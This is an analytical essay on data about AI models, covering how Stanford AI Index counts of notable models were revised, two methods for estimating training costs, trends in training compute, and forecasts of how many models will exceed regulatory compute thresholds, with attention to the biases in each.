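The 2024 AI Index also counts foundation models, which are very large models that can do many different tasks, using data from Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs project. It lists 149 foundation models for 2023, compared with 89 notable models. Both lists put the United States far ahead of China, by 109 to 20 for foundation models and 61 to 15 for notable ones. The second list adds some evidence for the US lead, but the two are not fully independent, because Epoch AI used Ecosystem Graphs to find models for its own database. Stanford HAI also warns that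 Ecosystem Graphs may under-report models from China and South Korea.

### Did the number of notable models fall?

The 2025 edition of the Stanford AI Index lists 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. The 2026 edition gives 50, 30 and 2 for 2025. Comparing the two editions suggests that China's output doubled and America's grew by a quarter.

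The 2026 edition reports the opposite, a decline from 2024 to 2025 in every major region. For that to be true, the revised 2024 counts would have to be above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China. China's 2024 count must therefore have risen from 15 to at least 31 between the two editions, and new releases can't explain the increase.

The worldwide totals show the size of these revisions.

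| Year of release | 2024 edition (data from 1 January 2024) | 2025 edition (data from 17 March 2025) | 2026 edition (data from 12 February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | 51 | 37 |
| 2022 | | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | | | 95 |

The first column is the sum of the sector counts, and the other two use the totals on the charts of release types. Stanford HAI warns that those totals may not match its other charts exactly, but for the newest year in each edition they equal the sum of the sector counts.

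The 2025 AI Index reported that the number of notable models fell 42%, from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. Stanford HAI suggested that larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches might explain the drop. The 2026 edition gave counts of 119 and 98 for the same years, a drop of 18%, which is less than half the decline first reported.

The decline reported for 2025 is much smaller, from 98 to 95, and is unlikely to mean anything. If the 2025 figure grows by 18% in its first year and the 2024 figure grows by another 13% in its second, as the 2023 figure did, the totals would be 112 for 2025 and 111 for 2024. If the 2025 figure instead grows by 61%, as the 2024 figure did, it would reach about 153, a large increase over 2024.

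Another approach is to compare each year's first published count, which was 89 for 2023, 61 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. 2024 was a low year by this measure, even though Epoch AI had eleven weeks after the year ended to find models, compared with six for 2025. But Epoch AI may have become faster at finding models, so a higher first count doesn't prove that developers released more.

Besides late additions, changes to the criteria for notability could have caused some of the revisions. The counts for 2016 to 2020 fell from 285 in total in the 2025 edition to 259 in the 2026 edition, with more than half of the loss in 2018. Google's count for the years before 2025 must also have fallen by 8, because its total since 2014 rose only from 187 to 191 even though it released 12 notable models in 2025. A higher citation threshold could explain these losses, and the new cost criterion could have added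 expensive models from 2023 and 2024. Stanford HAI mentions in its notes that Epoch AI keeps adding new and historic models, but not that models can also be removed from the count.

The totals alone don't show how much of the difference comes from late discoveries and how much from changed rules. Separating the two requires the model names in both snapshots and the criteria recorded for each. Without these, it is safer to compare years within a single edition and treat the latest year as provisional.

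### Uneven coverage and double counting

Epoch AI's coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from that period, but only 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018. It listed 215 models of any kind from before 2010, mostly taken from textbooks and reviews. More specialised fields, such as audio generation, probably have worse coverage even for recent years. Part of the growth in any chart of model counts that spans these periods therefore comes from differences in how thoroughly Epoch AI searched them.

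Stanford HAI acknowledges that Epoch AI may overlook releases from countries that receive less attention, and asks readers to report missing models.

Universities are at a disadvantage in the newest data because a company's model can qualify within weeks through its cost or number of users, while an academic model may need years to become highly cited. The 2025 AI Index listed no purely academic notable models for 2024, and Stanford HAI warned readers not to conclude that universities had produced none. The 2026 edition listed one for 2025, against 87 from industry. Industry's lead is too large for slow citations to explain fully, but its exact share, 91.6%, deserves some caution.

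Country totals can also count a model more than once, because Stanford HAI credits it to every country where an author's institution is based. A joint American and Chinese project counts once for each country. In the 2024 edition, the countries on the chart for 2023 add up to 109 models, while the sectors add up to 89. The United States had 61, which is 69% of the models but 56% of the country credits. The 69% is the share of models with some American involvement, and other countries may have worked on the same models. In Epoch AI's own file, an organisation that belongs to several countries can be labelled "Multinational", so filtering the file by country may not reproduce Stanford HAI's numbers.

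### One set of records, two training costs

The AI Index has also published training costs for some of the models. The 2024 edition gives $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports very different figures based on the same database.

| Estimate for the final training run | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
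|---|---|---|
| Price of renting the chips (Stanford HAI) | $78 million | $191 million |
| Hardware and energy (Cottier and colleagues) | $40 million | $30 million |

Cottier and Rahman of Epoch AI led the work on both the AI Index figures and the later paper, which the AI Index funded and which had two Stanford co-authors. The estimates differ because they measure different things.

The AI Index cost estimates multiply the hours the chips ran by the hourly price of renting them from a cloud provider, assuming the discount for a three-year commitment. This method is simple, but the largest developers usually own their chips or have private deals, so they pay less than the public price. On average, the rental method gives costs about twice as high as the other method.

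The hardware method starts from what the chips, servers and networking cost to buy, then charges the training run for the value they lose while it lasts. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of its value each year, or about 28%. Their formula for the hardware cost is:

Cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours, and the last two terms multiply to about 0.32. A chip worth $10,000 that runs for 90 days therefore adds about $800 to the cost of training, plus the cost of electricity.

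Gemini Ultra's cost estimate changes far more than GPT-4's because Google trained it on its own TPU chips, which it doesn't sell. Cottier and colleagues had to guess what a TPU costs Google. For the TPU v4, they estimated $2,203 from manufacturing costs and $12,119 from the market price of a comparable chip, then used the geometric mean, $5,176. Using the market figure instead would roughly double Gemini Ultra's hardware cost and probably make it more expensive than GPT-4 again, so it's unclear which of the two cost more.

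Neither method covers everything a developer spends. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost for GPT-4's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, was $90 million, excluding staff, and that buying the hardware outright would cost $800 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, but without a breakdown, that figure can't show which estimate is right.

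The choice of method matters much less for growth over time. Costs for frontier models rose 2.4-fold a year by the hardware method and 2.5-fold by the rental method. For a single model, Cottier and colleagues recommend the hardware method, and Epoch AI now uses it for the cost column in its database. The database lists Llama 2-70B at $1.1 million, while the AI Index for 2024 lists it at $3.9 million. At $1.1 million, the model passes the $1 million cost criterion for notability by only 10%, well within the error of such estimates, though it is also notable on several other grounds.

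## How to forecast from the data, and where it misleads

Forecasters use the model records mainly to estimate how large the biggest training runs will be in a few years. They measure how fast training compute has grown and extend the trend. Published growth rates differ a good deal, mostly because analysts measured different sets of models.

### Fitting a trend

Training compute has multiplied by a roughly constant factor each year, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. The analyst picks a set of models, plots the logarithm of each one's training compute against its release date, and fits the line that comes closest to the points:

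log10(training compute) = a + b × years

The slope, b, is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year. Compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year and doubles every 12 × 0.301 ÷ b months. A slope of 0.7 means fivefold growth a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months.

Epoch AI gets an interval by redrawing the sample at random a thousand times, with some models repeated and others left out, and fitting a new line each time. The spread of the slopes shows how much the estimated slope depends on which models are in the sample. It doesn't account for an error that affects all the compute estimates in the same way, or for a poor initial choice of models.

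### The 2022 paper and later estimates

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems and found three trends.

| Trend | Models | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

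The first trend roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The abstract gives a doubling time of 20 months for this period and the conclusion gives 18, but both fall within the interval. The third trend began with AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, when large companies started training models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others used.

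Separating the recent trends for regular and very large models helped explain why earlier estimates differed so widely. In a 2018 post, OpenAI estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems, while a later analysis found more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Both had fitted one line to a mixture of the two groups. But Sevilla and colleagues first chose the large-scale models by intuition and justified the choice statistically afterwards, and they said they were not confident in the distinction.

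Caution about extending the large-scale trend was justified. Someone who extended it from GPT-3, trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and released in May 2020, would have expected about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, announced that month, is more than eight times higher.

By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates and had replaced the large-scale group with a simpler one, the ten largest models at any given time. The growth rate still depended heavily on which models were included.

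| Models included, up to May 2024 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models since 2010 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Top ten since 2010 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Top ten since 2018, without two AlphaGo versions | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Top ten since 2018, with them | 3.3 times | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Top ten language models since mid-2020 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |

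Two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, account for the difference between the growth rates of 4.2 and 3.3. They used most of their compute to simulate games, and they were so large for their time that growth after them looks slow. The 9.5 rate is high because language models started small and spent several years catching up with the largest models of other kinds, which they could do only once.

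Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year. Starting from GPT-3, that rate gives between 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the time of Gemini Ultra, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^25 for that model. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemini Ultra was among the models used to measure the growth. With data only up to June 2020, the rate was 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the top ten, which would have given a range of about 1.8 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Even so, a forecaster using either rate in 2020 would have come within a factor of about five of the Gemini Ultra estimate, three and a half years ahead.

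Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth among the top five language models since 2020 at 5x per year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

The largest known training run as of December 2026 is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million hours on H100 chips, based on details of the earlier Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. These two figures imply that the chips ran at 57% of their peak speed if xAI used 16-bit numbers, which would be unusually high, or 29% if it used 8-bit numbers.

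The record for known training compute has hardly moved for almost two years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and growth of 5 times a year would have raised that nearly twentyfold by now. Larger undisclosed runs may exist, but developers also had reasons to hold back. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000, by his estimate, and needed them for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so a shortage of chips is a weaker explanation now. The figure of 5 times a year describes the period since 2020 as a whole and may not hold for 2026.

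### How far an error moves a date

Suppose someone wants to know when a training run will reach 10^28 FLOP. Starting from Grok 4 and assuming growth of 5 times a year, the answer is 22 months after its release, or May 2027. If the estimate for Grok 4 is wrong, the date moves by:

Months = 12 × log(error factor) ÷ log(5)

The error limit for a record labelled Confident is a factor of 3. A figure that is too high by that much delays the date by 8 months, to January 2028. For a Likely record, the limit is a factor of 10 and the delay is 17 months. For a Speculative record, the limit is a factor of about 31 and the delay is 26 months. Figures that are too low by the same factors bring the date forward by the same amounts.

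These shifts are small for a thirtyfold error because growth is so fast. They apply in full to a forecast that starts from one model. In a line fitted to dozens of models, errors partly cancel unless they are shared across models. For example, if analysts overestimated the compute of every recent model because they all assumed the same overly high utilization, the line would also be too steep.

The effect of an error in the slope grows with the length of the forecast. The twentyfold increase from Grok 4 to 10^28 FLOP would take 20 months if training compute grew sixfold a year and 26 months if it grew fourfold. A thousandfold increase would take 46 to 60 months. So for a forecast of a year or two, uncertainty about the starting point usually matters more than uncertainty about the slope.

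The interval also depends on the trend continuing, and one cause of the trend may soon end. Epoch AI found that developers of frontier language models have lengthened their training runs by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer could start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, compute growth would slow from 5 times a year to between 2.9 and 3.6 times, which is outside the current interval. Developers could make up for the loss by using more chips at once.

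Release dates add a further bias. Sevilla told Filan that Epoch AI uses them because outsiders often don't know when training began. He expected the models inside companies to be two or even four times as large as the public ones. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, that puts the companies 5 to 10 months ahead of the chart.

### How many models will pass a threshold?

Some laws apply to any model above a fixed amount of training compute, so regulators need to know how many models will exceed it. Two forecasts of that number from spring 2025 both used Epoch's data on notable models.

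Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total computing used for AI. They assumed it would grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, a weighted average of 6.3 from Epoch AI's records and 3.4 from a separate forecast of chip supply. They also assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as developers had from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different inputs.

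Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run. It projects that run's compute from investment, chip prices and training time, projects the number of notable models per year, and assumes their compute is distributed below the largest run as it has been historically. The median scenario continues past trends until a single training cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. The conservative scenario stops at $30 billion and the aggressive one reaches $1 trillion. These limits partly reflect judgement. Epoch first assumed $300 billion and $2 trillion, but cut both figures after seeing how much electricity all the models together would need.

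| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 FLOP (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 (10 to 80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from its conservative to its aggressive scenario.

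Both teams tested their methods on past data. Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every count they checked for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the model to data from those same years. Epoch AI ran a stricter test, using only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. Its predictions were off by an average of 5 models across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models.

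Forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP have been accurate so far, but they haven't been tested much. Epoch AI's list had 33 such models by mid-2025, about as many as Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies, but around 30 of them already existed when the forecast came out.

The forecasts for 10^26 look too high. The same list has only two models above that level, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Opus 4 may be too high. Adding Grok 4 makes three, which is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025 and well below Epoch AI's forecast of 10. Developers would have had to release nine more to reach even the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for 2026, and Anthropic has since put most of its 2026 models at or below 10^26. Secrecy could explain some of the gap, because models without a compute estimate aren't counted. For the same reason, a new count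 from the current file is best treated as a minimum.

If the count really is this low, the weak point is the assumption that a company with far more computing will use it for a far larger training run. Epoch AI's conservative scenario gave a different reason, that disappointing progress would stop investment, but investment has kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

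### Use in policy and research

In the acknowledgements of its threshold report, Epoch AI thanks an official at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for support and input throughout the project. This is the clearest sign of government interest in these forecasts. It shows that a government took part in the work, but not that the results changed any decision.

The link to the 2023 US executive order is weaker still, since it rests on Sevilla's suspicion that the drafters used Epoch AI's data to choose 10^26 FLOP as the threshold. He may be right, but they could have got the same round number by asking the companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Framework, a later US rule with the same threshold.

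The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and its duties for their developers began in August 2025. The forecasts above don't directly give the number of models the Act will regulate. As Kumar and Manning point out, the Act doesn't cover models released only outside the EU, such as in China, and it may not cover image and video generators. But it may cover companies that modify someone else's model, which neither forecast counts. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest model. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the record, their median forecast would be a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

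*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) uses Epoch's records to estimate the energy and metals required to train notable models, and finds exponential growth despite more efficient chips. Only 234 of the 897 models (26%) had enough information to include. The trend therefore covers only the better-documented models, and some of the largest models come from the most secretive developers.

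### Adding up a company's models

Adding up the training compute of a company's notable models underestimates its total computing, because the database covers only final training runs of known models. It leaves out experiments, failed runs and anything the company never released. One such calculation implied that OpenAI's research in 2023 and 2024 used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research computing in 2024 alone.

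There is a reasonable defence of using such totals in some statistical work. The calculation came from a study of how easily AI companies can replace researchers with computing. Let K be the recorded computing, L the amount of research labour, and w/r the price of labour relative to computing. If the true amount of computing is q times K, then:

ln(K/L) = constant − ln(q) + σ × ln(w/r)

The study set out to estimate σ, which measures how readily companies substitute between computing and researchers. If the undercount, q, is unrelated to their relative prices, it changes only the constant, and the estimate of σ is right even when the totals are thirty times too low. But companies have become more secretive and run more experiments, so q has probably risen over the same years in which computing got cheaper and researchers' pay went up. If so, the estimate of σ would be wrong too.

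That defence doesn't work for the totals themselves. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Someone looking only at those two models would conclude that OpenAI was cutting back. The estimates in Epoch AI's AI Chip Users database, which start from each company's total capacity, are a much better source for totals.

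### Separating better methods from more computing

Models improve partly because developers use more compute and partly because they find better methods. In 2024 Sevilla told Filan that better methods were cutting the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. That estimate came from a study by Ho and colleagues, who compared language models' size, training data and release date with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

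Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this approach can give a badly wrong answer. Ho and colleagues assumed that methods improve steadily with time and are equally good at every company in a given year. In reality some companies have better methods than others, and they probably decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. In Whitfill's simplified version, which considers only the amount of training data, D:

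ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(D) − c × years − β × ε

Here ε is how far a company's methods are ahead of or behind those of its time, which the databases don't record. The rate of progress in methods is c/β. If companies with better methods also use more data, the analysis underestimates this rate because it attributes some of the methods' effect to the data. The estimate is too high if these companies use less data because they can win without it.

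The error could be large. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between ε and ln(D) produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. These numbers depend on how much he assumed companies differ. He also gives some evidence that Ho and colleagues may have overstated progress. They estimated β at about 0.04, while experiments that hold the methods fixed put it at about 0.37, which would mean they overstated progress by a factor of about nine.

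I would be wary of that factor of nine, and so is Whitfill, who calls it a first pass.

Ho and colleagues attribute the low value to the scale of the language models in their dataset, though the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Their data also include models of different sizes released at about the same time, which helps, but size and date still rise together. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias, because companies would still choose their own scale. Whitfill proposes experiments that vary compute and methods separately, or data from cases where something unrelated to a company's methods, such as a chip shortage, changed how much compute it could use.

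### Comparing test scores with compute inferred from them

Using imputed compute values to study how test scores depend on compute is circular. Models with imputed values fall close to the existing curve because their compute figures came from that curve, so the relationship looks tighter than it is.

Imputation also hides efficient models. On a chart with its imputed value, DeepSeek-V2 would look like an ordinary model with a large training run.

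Leaving out the imputed values, though, tilts the sample towards developers who publish their training details. It excludes Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, because Epoch AI's figures for all three are imputed.

Imputed values do less harm in a chart of compute over time, which isn't used to explain test scores. When Epoch AI compared growth inside and outside China, it added 11 models with imputed values, including GPT-4o, and found that they didn't noticeably change the main results. Running an analysis with and without imputed values takes little effort.

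### Judging China by its notable models

Chinese models have been less likely to qualify as notable, so a chart of notable models alone can make China look further behind than it is. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, and the notability filter excluded all but 156 of them.

Epoch AI therefore used the full database, as it stood on 7 January 2025, to compare models from China with those from elsewhere. It selected the models that were among the ten largest in their group at any time and kept the language and multimodal ones, which left 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere. Since late 2021, compute had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year in China and 4.8 a year outside it. At China's growth rate, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level others had already reached.

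The full database fixes the notability problem but leaves others. Epoch AI's staff have more trouble finding models through Chinese-language documents, although they think they miss few of the largest. The result also depends on how the analyst fits the line. A slightly different rule for choosing between fits gives growth of 3.5 times a year for China and 4.3 for the rest, and cuts the two years to one and a half. China was behind and growing more slowly under either rule, but the difference in growth rates is much smaller under the second. The data are also almost two years old now.
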